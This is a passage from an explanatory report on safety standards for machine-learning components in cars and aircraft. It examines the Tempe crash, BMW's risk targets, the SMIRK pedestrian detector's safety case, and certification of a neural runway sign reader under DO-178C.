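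A human supervisor may not be enough to restore controllability. In Tempe, according to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The operator in the car had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Her instructions were to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Yet she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

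If a hazard had appeared at a random moment in that drive, there is about a one-in-three chance that she would have been looking down, which is far from the 90% success rate that C2 requires. One operator is not representative, but Uber caught 18 operators violating its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it checked its camera footage only occasionally.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation and notice failures less reliably as they become rarer, so improving the car can make its operator less effective. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. After the crash, it went back to two and added a camera that sounds a chime when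 the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures could justify a better controllability rating than the arrangement at the time of the crash, but only for hazards that leave people time to react.

A remote operator has the same difficulties with attention and also relies on video sent over a mobile network. At 72 km/h, a car travels 10 metres during a half-second delay, before the operator sees a new hazard. Remote staff are more useful once the car has stopped safely and its software cannot determine how to continue. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses its remote staff to advise the software rather than steer the car. This advice does not make a sudden failure at speed easier to control, so the controllability class remains C3.

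### Setting a target for the whole car

Since an automated car cannot rely on the driver, developers can set a limit on how often it injures people and work backwards from that limit. Werling and colleagues describe how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The criterion is a "positive risk balance", meaning that using the system must on average lead to fewer injuries than human driving. They chose the numbers below to illustrate the method, so these are not BMW's actual targets.

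Suppose that in a billion hours of comparable driving, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. The rate of severe or fatal injuries is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the system must stay below it by a safety factor. Engineers divide this total among the hazardous scenarios. The risk from each scenario is

rate of injury = rate of scenario × P(system fails) × P(collision) × P(injury),

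where each probability (P) assumes that the preceding events have happened.

In one scenario, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. This happens once every 50 hours, a collision is certain if the system does not react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If engineers allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, the system must react in all but one in two million cases (a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷). The ordinary ASIL ratings for this scenario, S3, E2 and C3, give only ASIL B.

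BMW would need about two million successful trials to show such a low failure rate directly. Its engineers instead use three separate detectors (radar, camera and lidar), and the car brakes if at least two of them detect an obstacle. In another example, the three detectors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians out of 1,000. Adding one miss to each count as a precaution gives failure probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the complete car to the same standard would take about 100 times as much data.

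This saving depends heavily on the detectors failing independently. If one encounter in 10,000 takes place in fog that blinds two detectors at once, the combined failure probability is about ten times higher. BMW's engineers train the detectors on separate data, and their method includes an analysis of shared causes of failure. Even so, all three detectors must remain at ASIL B. They do not qualify for ASIL decomposition, because each one sometimes fails and so cannot meet the safety requirement alone.

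The engineers then simulate the scenario many times with varying speeds, distances and detection errors. In the example, 100,000 simulated cases give a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The car's speed contributes most to the risk in the simulation, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane and repeat the calculation. After the system goes on sale, they monitor the fleet and can switch the function off on particular stretches of road.

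The method replaces a vague demand for safety with numbers that others can dispute, but it does not cover software faults, which BMW handles through the usual ASIL measures. It also excludes collisions caused by other people's misconduct that the system cannot prevent. The woman in Tempe was crossing illegally, so a developer might be tempted to exclude her death, although Volvo's simulations suggest that ordinary emergency braking could have saved her.

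Two newer documents cover the whole safety argument for an automated car. UL 4600, first published by the American standards organisation UL in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers who follow it write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600 lists what the argument must address but sets no maximum crash rate. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing and checking automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4.

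Waymo also supports its case by comparing its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas. This is direct evidence about cars with nobody at the wheel, but it accumulates much faster for minor crashes than for deaths. A service would have to drive more than 300 million kilometres without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is less deadly than the average American driver.

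## A learned pedestrian detector under the automotive standards

Developers cannot work out from a safety target for a whole car how to build and check each part of it. For conventional software, they can follow the graded lists of methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262. But carmakers now use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images. Such a network runs on numbers set by training rather than rules written by a programmer, so many of the methods in Part 6 cannot be applied to it.

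### Which software methods still apply

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard's 2011 edition. They assessed the 34 that apply to single software units, because they assumed developers would train individual components and program the connections between them. About 40% of the 34, or roughly 14, had no meaning for a trained model. The other 20 or so either applied directly or needed adapting. The table gives examples from this analysis and from a longer one that two of the three researchers published a year later.

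| Result for a neural network | Examples |
|---|---|
| Applies | Testing values at the edge of the permitted range; measuring memory and processing time; injecting faults, for instance by changing the network's numbers at random |
| Needs adapting | Walking through the design with reviewers; measuring structural coverage |
| Does not apply | Using each variable name only once; limiting pointers; comparing a design model with the finished code |

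Of the techniques that ISO highly recommends, most of those that carried over unchanged were for the lower ASILs, so the standard was least useful for the most dangerous functions.

Some of the failures are trivial. The rule about variable names exists to help reviewers understand the code, and Salay and colleagues proposed that ISO should require accepted methods of making a component easier to understand, whatever form they take. This works only if such methods exist for neural networks, and few did in 2017.

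### No specification and no readable design

The longer analysis, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), traces most of the trouble to two causes. The first is that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian is. "An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head" describes many pedestrians, but it leaves out someone in a wheelchair and relies on words such as "leg" that are just as hard to define in terms of pixels. The training pictures can't replace a specification, because they can never include every possible input.

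The other cause is that people cannot read the finished design. A reviewer can follow a line of code that compares a distance with a limit, but not the millions of learned numbers in the detector.

Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of Part 6 would still apply given each problem considered alone, counting a highly recommended method twice as much as a recommended one. Verification here means checking the design and code against the specification, for example by inspection, and testing means running the software.

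| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No complete specification, but a readable design | 50% | 52% |
| A complete specification, but no readable design | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, so it can keep at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods.

Errors also remain in a correctly trained network, the obstacle that Werling and colleagues stressed. Retraining may correct the errors on some test pictures and introduce errors on others. Yet Salay and Czarnecki conclude that under ISO 26262's testing rules, every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment at every ASIL.

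They recommend that developers write down whatever they can specify. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, for example, so a program can reject a taller "pedestrian". Moving a person one pixel to the right should not change the answer, and testers can check this on any number of pictures. Developers should also specify the data, including which people, distances and weather the pictures must cover.

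Their most useful proposal is that developers should decide, before any training begins, whether they can specify the safety requirement completely, and write a conventional program if they can. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a learned component, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does not, because suitable sensors and ordinary signal processing can meet it. Where braking for any obstacle is acceptable, the stricter obstacle requirement is also easier to check.

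### SMIRK, a detector with a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety arguments, so a Swedish group of researchers and companies built SMIRK, a demonstration emergency braking system, and released its code, data and complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) describes the system, which runs only in a simulator and should not be installed in a real car.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, the system sends the latest camera picture to a neural network with about 7.5 million learned parameters, which looks for a pedestrian. Any detection must then pass two checks. One rejects pictures that are too unlike the training data, and the other applies simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in mid-air. If the detection passes both, the car brakes with full force.

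The group deliberately chose an easy operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, with clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

A hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which the group rated as very severe but easy for the driver to control by braking. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the group calls ghost braking and rated as possibly fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The second rating goes beyond the stated domain, which has no other traffic that could hit the car from behind.

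### The data and the results

The simulator has eight pedestrian figures. The group ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and added 100 scenarios with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. They then divided the figures among three sets of pictures:

| Set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development, for training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
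| Internal test, for the developers | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification, for independent testers | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The network never saw a child or a construction worker during training, which makes the verification set a real test of whether it can recognise new people. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model ran that test on 208,884 pictures. These were the results for four of the requirements:

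| Requirement | Limit applied | Network alone | With the unfamiliar-input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the network's performance because the group divided the number of correct detections by the total number of pictures, including those with no pedestrian in view. SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It took at most 52 milliseconds per picture, about half the time allowed.

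On its own, the network exceeded the limit on false detections. Roughly half of its 330 errors were pyramids it had mistaken for pedestrians. The rest were children it had detected but outlined badly, which count as false detections even though braking would be right. With the check in place, false detections fell to 23 and the system rejected every plain shape.

For the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-picture runs, but the group tested against a limit of 3%. The complete system scored 2.3%, so it passed the test but would have failed the written requirement.

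### Whom the check rejected

The check for unfamiliar pictures uses a second neural network, called an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the picture around the detected object and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on pictures from the training set, it rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the copy differs too much from the original, SMIRK ignores the detection.

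This removed most of the false detections but made SMIRK miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres, 2,927 instead of 165. The published counts for men, women and children show who the additional 2,762 were:

| Figure in the verification set | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the check | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
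| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |

These counts cover all distances, and most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range SMIRK's requirements cover. But all the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were pictures of the construction worker. If the two adults appear equally often at that range, SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of the nearby pictures, which is above the 7% limit that the system met only on average.

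The likely reason is the worker's clothing, since the three people in the training pictures wore casual or business clothes. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group and show that the system meets its limits for them. They do not make the same calculation for the worker, although their requirements say that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever they look like.

These rejections are more serious because SMIRK is designed to ignore an object for the rest of the encounter once the check has rejected it. A single bad picture can therefore prevent the car from braking at all.

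### Tests of the whole system

The group also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with plain shapes. They chose these from 2,754 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the first of the two collisions, it slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before hitting someone who had started 15 metres away. In the second, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and repeat tests with slightly different numbers also succeeded.

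The scenarios were not a random sample of real encounters. Even if they had been, 25 successes in 25 attempts would show with 95% confidence only that the system brakes in at least 89% of encounters. SMIRK also brakes early, which makes collisions easier to avoid. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, but it needs only about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A production system that waits longer, to avoid annoying or endangering people with false alarms, would have less room for a late detection.

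The simulator limits all of these results. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in the pictures unless someone adds it, so the network never had to tell a person from a deer, a signpost or a shadow. Every pedestrian has the same radar reflection. Even in these simple scenes, the complete system missed 22% of the pedestrians who were partly cut off by the edge of the picture.

### How the safety case fits together

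The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS divides the argument into six stages and prescribes 34 documents, data sets and other items to support it.

| Stage | What the developers must argue | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector's task follows from the safety needs of the whole system | Hazard analysis, description of the system and its domain |
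| Requirements | The detector's requirements are sufficient for that task | List of requirements, record of a formal inspection |
| Data | The pictures are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, the three data sets, statistical checks |
| Learning | The model was trained suitably and performs well in development | Training log, internal test results |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data it has never seen | The independent test |
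| Deployment | The model still works inside the braking system | The simulated scenarios, a log of known errors |

AMLAS restores some of the traceability that a neural network otherwise lacks. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in the network, but the SMIRK group could trace it to the data. For example, a matrix links the requirement that the detector recognise people of any appearance with a requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the domain.

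Such a link can mislead. The construction worker was in the full dataset, so the data requirement was met, but he was not in the training set. A reviewer who read only the matrix would not notice this.

The limits have a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted most of the others from earlier research. They checked that the values were workable, but did not derive them from an ASIL or from an acceptable number of deaths. The safety case can therefore show that the detector meets its requirements without showing that meeting them makes it safe enough for a particular ASIL.

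### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

When the SMIRK group did this work, carmakers had no ISO document on the safety of learned components in general. ISO 21448, on functional insufficiencies, gives little guidance on how to train a model. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

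Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive AI safety requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements. For SMIRK, the requirement to brake if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent would lead to limits on missed detections, which would have to hold for different people and conditions. A limit for each type of pedestrian would have exposed the problem with the construction worker.

The data have their own life cycle, in which developers specify the data they need, design and collect the data set, verify it against the specification and validate that it suits its purpose. They also maintain it after the car goes on sale, because roads, vehicles and clothes change. If a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular, for example, a data set that was once complete will lack pictures of it.

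Developers must also analyse the model's insufficiencies and look for their causes. For SMIRK, they would start from the rejected worker, trace the rejection to the clothing in the training pictures, and add pictures or change the check. ISO 26262 has no obvious place for this analysis, because nothing has malfunctioned.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives no general figure for how many errors are acceptable and has no equivalent of the graded tables in Part 6 of ISO 26262. A team with an ASIL A detector and a team with an ASIL D detector can follow the same steps, and each must justify how much data, testing and independent review is enough. This gap is serious because the main purpose of an ASIL is to set the amount of work. It exists because nobody has shown which extra activities make a neural network ten times less likely to miss a pedestrian, so a graded table would have had little evidence behind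 it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is the general counterpart for all industries. It gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing safety standards as they are. In Class II, they need additional methods but can identify suitable ones. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report separately grades how the AI is used, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety.

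SMIRK's detector makes decisions within a safety function, which is the most demanding use. Its class is less clear, because the AMLAS evidence supports Class II only if it establishes a low enough error rate, and that is open to dispute. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements. Its planned parts on requirements, guidance and examples were still drafts in 2025.

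### Can a simple monitor take over the ASIL?

Many designers try to avoid defining what ASIL D means for a neural network by using ASIL decomposition, which lets two independent parts share a requirement if each can meet it alone. They rate the network QM(D), which means ordinary quality control, and develop a simple conventional monitor to ASIL D. Splitting the requirement into two ASIL B parts would help less, because someone would still have to define what ASIL B means for a network.

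Whether this works depends on the hazard. The monitor can guard against unwanted braking without recognising a person, by allowing hard braking only if the radar measures a solid object in the car's path, close enough to require it. At 70 km/h that might be 30 metres. If the network falsely detects a pedestrian on an empty road, the car does not brake. Engineers can specify and test this rule completely, as they can the limit on steering force that Werling and colleagues described in 2025 for a lane-keeping system.

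The monitor would still let the car brake for a cardboard box, so the safety goal has to change from "brake only for pedestrians" to "brake only for nearby obstacles". SMIRK would gain little from the monitor because its radar must already have detected an object before the network processes an image. Its false detections are therefore real objects that the network misclassifies as people.

Missed pedestrians are much harder for the monitor to catch, because it has to detect the person itself. If a simple program could do this reliably, the network would be unnecessary. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a program that brakes for every object, which may be acceptable for a slow shuttle in a factory yard. On a public road, it would also brake for drifting plastic bags and so make the other hazard worse.

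They also describe a compromise in which a cautious rule takes over when the network has low confidence, such as treating every object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The rule does not help when the network is wrong but has high confidence.

SMIRK's check cannot serve as the ASIL D half of a split. It runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel a correct detection but cannot restore a missing one. Its errors therefore added to the network's in the verification test. The check is also a neural network, trained on the same three people, and it uses the same camera image. If glare hides a pedestrian from the network, the check has no detection to examine.

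A better monitor would use a different sensor and different data, but even this does not guarantee independence. Small, distant and half-hidden people are hard for cameras and radars alike. What matters is how often the monitor fails when the network has already failed:

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the network has missed).

Testers cannot estimate the last term from ordinary encounters. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of the pedestrians the network misses, testers need 299 such pedestrians, and the monitor must catch them all. Finding that many would take about 150,000 encounters. A monitor that catches 99% of all pedestrians might catch only half of the ones the network misses, and the combined failure rate would then be 50 times higher than the rate calculated by assuming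 independence.

BMW's three obstacle detectors do not qualify for decomposition, so its engineers estimate how often the detectors fail together instead of relying on a lower safety level.

Like the hands-off driving feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed in 2026, a network labelled QM(D) still needs an analysis of its insufficiencies, even with an ASIL D monitor. This analysis is particularly important for pedestrians whom the monitor cannot detect either.

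## A neural network that reads runway signs, checked against DO-178C

ISO 26262 prescribes methods, so developers are stuck when a method makes no sense for a neural network. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets objectives instead, and developers may propose their own ways of meeting them. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) checked one by one whether a neural network that stops learning before it enters service could meet these objectives as written. They concluded that it could at level D, the lowest level with any objectives, but not at level C or above.

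### Moving the training out of the software process

Under DO-178C, developers start with high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. They then derive low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. People write both in an ordinary project, but a neural network gets its behaviour from training, and DO-178C has no step for training.

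Dmitriev and colleagues therefore place the training outside the software process, at the level of the aircraft system. The software team receives the finished network and treats it as the low-level requirements. A trained network is a long series of simple calculations with fixed numbers, called weights, so a programmer can turn it into code without making design decisions. DO-331, the companion document on model-based development, already allows a similar arrangement, in which system engineers hand over a design model and programmers write code from it. The high-level requirements remain ordinary sentences, such as "the network must find at least 95% of the signs".

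The researchers could instead have treated the weights as a parameter file, like a configuration table that the program reads when it starts. They rejected this option because developers would then have to verify all the behaviour the file's contents produce, which is impossible for a large network.

Their arrangement puts the training outside the scope of DO-178C. The system guideline, ARP4754A, treats components as black boxes and has no specific rules for training data, so a team could follow both documents without having to check whether the training pictures were any good.

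### The objectives that break

Traceability is the first objective the network fails to meet. In conventional code, a reviewer can trace a requirement about flaps to the line that checks the flaps, but no particular weight in a network makes it recognise red signs, because the behaviour comes from all the weights together. For the same reason, developers cannot meet the related objective of identifying any low-level requirement that does not follow from a higher one and reporting it to the safety assessors. For example, a network might have learned to look for the mown grass around a sign, and nobody reading the weights would notice.

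Reviewers also have to confirm that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, which they cannot do by reading millions of numbers. Running the network on test pictures can replace some of the review, much as DO-331 lets developers simulate a design model, but it does not restore traceability.

The last group of objectives concerns test coverage. Developers must show that their tests cover every low-level requirement, which is impossible if nobody can say what each weight requires. They must also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. For a network this is easy but almost meaningless, because most of the code looks like this:

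```
for each neuron:
    total = starting_value
    for each input:
        total = total + weight * input
    if total > 0: output = total
    else: output = 0
```

The network's code runs the same loops for every picture. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Pei and colleagues, *DeepXplore*, in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. Stricter criteria hardly help. In a network with thousands of neurons, a single picture will make some neurons' totals positive and others negative, so it also achieves decision coverage. Because the decision has only one condition, the same picture achieves modified condition/decision coverage too. A network that labels every sign a taxiway marker would therefore meet these criteria as easily as an accurate one.

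### Why level D escapes

At level D, developers test the finished program against its high-level requirements, and the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The network counts as low-level requirements, so level D omits the objectives it cannot meet. The remaining objectives cover written requirements, tests based on them, and matters such as planning and version control, which work for a network much as they do for any other software.

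An ordinary level D program can also enter service without a code review, so networks are not getting special treatment. The result shows only that developers can produce the evidence DO-178C requires at level D. That evidence doesn't establish whether the network recognises signs well enough. If the requirement said that the network must find 60% of the signs, a network that found 61% could comply, but somebody would still have to justify the 60% outside the software process.

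### The sign reader at level D

To try out the analysis, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, built a prototype that looks for signs beside runways and taxiways while an aircraft is on the ground. They described three uses for the same network:

| Use | What happens when the network finds a sign | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's aid | The system reads the sign aloud; the pilot keeps looking outside | D |
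| Safety monitor | The system warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they do not react | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | The aircraft steers by the signs | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

The network only locates each sign and decides whether it is red (a mandatory instruction) or yellow (information). A separate text-recognition program reads the words. The study excluded that program, so its results do not cover errors such as confusing runway 27L with 27R.

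The researchers made most of their pictures with FlightGear, a flight simulator, at four airports in varying weather and light. They kept 500 and split them at random into 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real pictures from online cockpit videos. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, a figure the researchers say they "selected arbitrarily". It scored above 99% on the combined test pictures.

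That score is weak evidence of how the network would perform at a real airport. The network did worse on the test pictures at first, so the researchers examined its failures, corrected the data and retrained it until it passed. The test pictures therefore influenced the network they were meant to test. The SMIRK group avoided this by giving its verification pictures to independent testers.

The scoring was also lenient. The study calls its measure precision, but calculates it as correct detections divided by the number of signs present, so a false detection in a normal picture did not lower the score. A separate set of pictures without signs tested for false detections, though. In pictures with poor visibility, the network passed if it found the sign correctly or reported nothing, so a network that never reported anything would have passed that part.

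The 50 real pictures were too few to establish that the network finds signs reliably. Even if they were a random sample with one sign each, and the network had found every sign, this would show with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 94% of such signs. The data were sufficient for the researchers' purpose, which was to demonstrate a procedure rather than certify a product.

A real level D project has since gone further. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the FAA has approved a means of compliance for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Its developers can check its answers against the old algorithm's for as many inputs as they like, an advantage that developers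 of a sign reader lack.

### Two networks for level C

At level C the missing objectives apply. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes making up for them through system design and some checks specific to machine learning. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a sign reader built this way for use as a safety monitor. Two different networks process each picture, and a conventional program compares their answers. The researchers argue that each network then needs only level D, although the whole system is level C. ARP4754 allows a similar reduction for level A functions.

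| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first picks out likely places and then classifies them |
| Layers in its main part | 19 | 50 |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of its pictures | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware and different testers.

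The comparison program passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Each network draws a box around the sign. The program divides the area both boxes share by the total area they cover, and the result must reach 0.32. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share half a box and cover one and a half, which gives 0.33 and just passes. The researchers chose the limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A higher limit would have caught more errors but blocked more correct answers.

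They then went through 23 objectives that level C adds, leaving out those on source code because writing code from a network raises no new difficulty.

| How the study dealt with the objective | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met it directly | 14 | Testing the networks on pictures to show that the low-level requirements are accurate |
| Tested the network itself instead of the finished code | 4 | Showing that the code complies with the low-level requirements |
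| Relied on the two-network design | 4 | Tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones |
| Left it out | 1 | Checking how the parts of the program exchange data and control |

The study's summary credits the two-network design with five objectives, but its detailed table shows four: traceability, the reporting of requirements that do not follow from higher ones, test coverage of low-level requirements, and statement coverage. All four fall under the traceability and coverage problems that the 2021 analysis identified.

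A hidden error in one network will probably show up as a disagreement with the other. The second network therefore supports an argument that those problems matter less, although it does not solve them.

### How independent the networks are

This argument works only if the two networks seldom make the same mistake, and the study does not measure how often they do. It reports an average overlap of 0.66 between the boxes and a precision of 100% for the second network on its test pictures. In the usual sense of precision, every sign that network reported was real, but the figure does not count the signs it missed.

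The evidence that the two networks fail independently is that they differ in design, tools, data and developers. Knight and Leveson's programs were written by different people but still did not fail independently. The two networks share a forward-facing camera, and their data requirements name the same three airports. Sun on the lens or a faded sign could cause both to fail.

If each network independently misreads one sign in 100, both will misread the same sign once in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that joint misreadings are rarer than that, testers would need to find none in about 30,000 signs, but the data set that the study traces to its requirements has 552 pictures.

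A comparison also protects better against false alarms than against missed signs. If only one network detects a "do not enter" sign, the program marks the output as invalid and the aircraft does not brake. If both networks miss the sign, there are no detections to compare. This is a problem because the safety monitor is there for the times when the pilots do not notice the sign themselves.

The same study has a more useful idea for traceability, which is to link requirements to pictures, as the SMIRK group did, because nobody can link them to weights. The study's researchers tagged each picture with the airport, weather, time of day and distance it shows, and wrote a tool that counts the pictures for each requirement. The published counts include 228 pictures in fair weather but only 48 in snow. The four weather conditions add up to 480, so 72 of the 552 pictures apparently have no weather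 tag, which is the kind of gap such a tool should reveal.

The counts cannot show whether the data requirements make sense. In the level D study, the network had to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, and Dmitriev and colleagues kept that study's operational requirements for level C. But their data requirements cover only distances of 10 to 16 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so it would roll past a sign first recognised at 16 metres.

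A regulator might not accept two level D networks where level C is required. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system, so each network would seem to need level C. The researchers could reply that they lowered the level because of the second network, not because of the larger system, but they would still have to show that the networks are independent.

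### Measuring coverage inside the network

If code coverage is uninformative, developers could instead measure what happens inside the network. Dmitriev and colleagues name two candidate measures in their level D study, neuron activation coverage and boundary coverage. Activation coverage is usually the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test picture. Boundary coverage measures whether the tests have produced activations outside the range seen on the training pictures.

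Unlike statement coverage, these measures can at least distinguish between some test sets. But activation coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so with a very low threshold one picture would again achieve full coverage.

A coverage measure is useful if raising it makes the tests more likely to find faults. For conventional code this connection is easy to see. In the stabiliser example, the tests that completed modified condition/decision coverage also exposed the programmer's mistake. Activating more of a network's neurons has no such direct connection to finding faults. Suppose someone swapped the labels for red and yellow signs in the training pictures. The network would learn the swap, and a varied set of test pictures could activate every neuron while every answer was wrong. Testers would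 find the fault by comparing the answers with the correct labels, and measuring coverage would not help them.

If the network misreads only signs half covered by snow, a test set without such signs will miss the fault, even if all the labels are right. The test set could still achieve complete activation coverage, because its pictures may activate the same neurons as the snowy signs would.

To justify a coverage measure, researchers would have to put known faults into networks and check whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more of them than equally large sets with lower coverage. They would then have to decide how much coverage each assurance level needs. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote that the new measures needed more analysis before anyone could match them to these levels. In their 2023 study, they still found no relevant measure for their two networks and relied on the two-network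 design instead.

The values inside a network may be more useful in flight. Developers could record the range of each neuron's values on normal pictures and have the system raise an alarm when a new picture produces a value outside that range. Like SMIRK's check for unfamiliar pictures, this check could also reject correct detections.

### What blocks levels B and A

The autonomous version of the sign reader needs level B or A, because there may be nobody watching for the signs, and Dmitriev and colleagues left it for future work. Independent researchers Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a few applications have shown compatibility with conventional assurance up to level C, but that standard verification and validation are insufficient above it. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, are more sceptical. They consider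 the current standards not directly applicable to machine learning, for reasons that include the uncertainty of the models, the use of data to specify behaviour, and the limits on what reviewers can learn by looking inside a model.

The objectives added at levels B and A do little to close these gaps. The extra coverage criteria are trivial for a network to meet, as the code above shows. Independent checks on more of the work do not help if neither the author nor the checker can interpret the weights.

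In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) consider using a network in a level A function under the usual split, with a simple monitor at level A. The network would have to reach level C. In the sign study, each network alone was level D and only the pair reached level C, so the study does not show that a single network can fill this role.

Fenn and colleagues warn that a monitor that checks whether an output lies within a permitted range may not show whether the output is safe, while a more elaborate monitor is harder to verify. A monitor for the sign reader could compare each reading with an airport map and the aircraft's satellite position, and stop the aircraft if they disagreed. Developers could build it as ordinary level A software. It would catch a misreading of a sign on the map, but not of a temporary sign at a closed taxiway. Stopping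 would also be dangerous if the aircraft was already on a runway in use.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at level A or B, so even a good monitor would not currently be enough for approval in Europe.

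## From a failure-rate target to an error rate per image

At every assurance level, someone has to decide how many signs a network may miss. The runway sign reader's developers chose their 95% target arbitrarily, and the SMIRK group took its 93% from a worked example. Developers of conventional software don't face this decision because DO-178C assigns software a level but no failure rate. Developers can measure a neural network's error rate on labelled images, so they need to know what rate is low enough.

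In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives an error rate per image from an aircraft's safety objectives. The example is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign.

### From flight hours to signs

A camera on the aircraft sends images to a neural network, which looks for the sign. A conventional program counts the detections and decides whether a sign is there. If it decides there is one, a controller triggers a warning in the cockpit. The system can also brake, but Pai leaves that function out.

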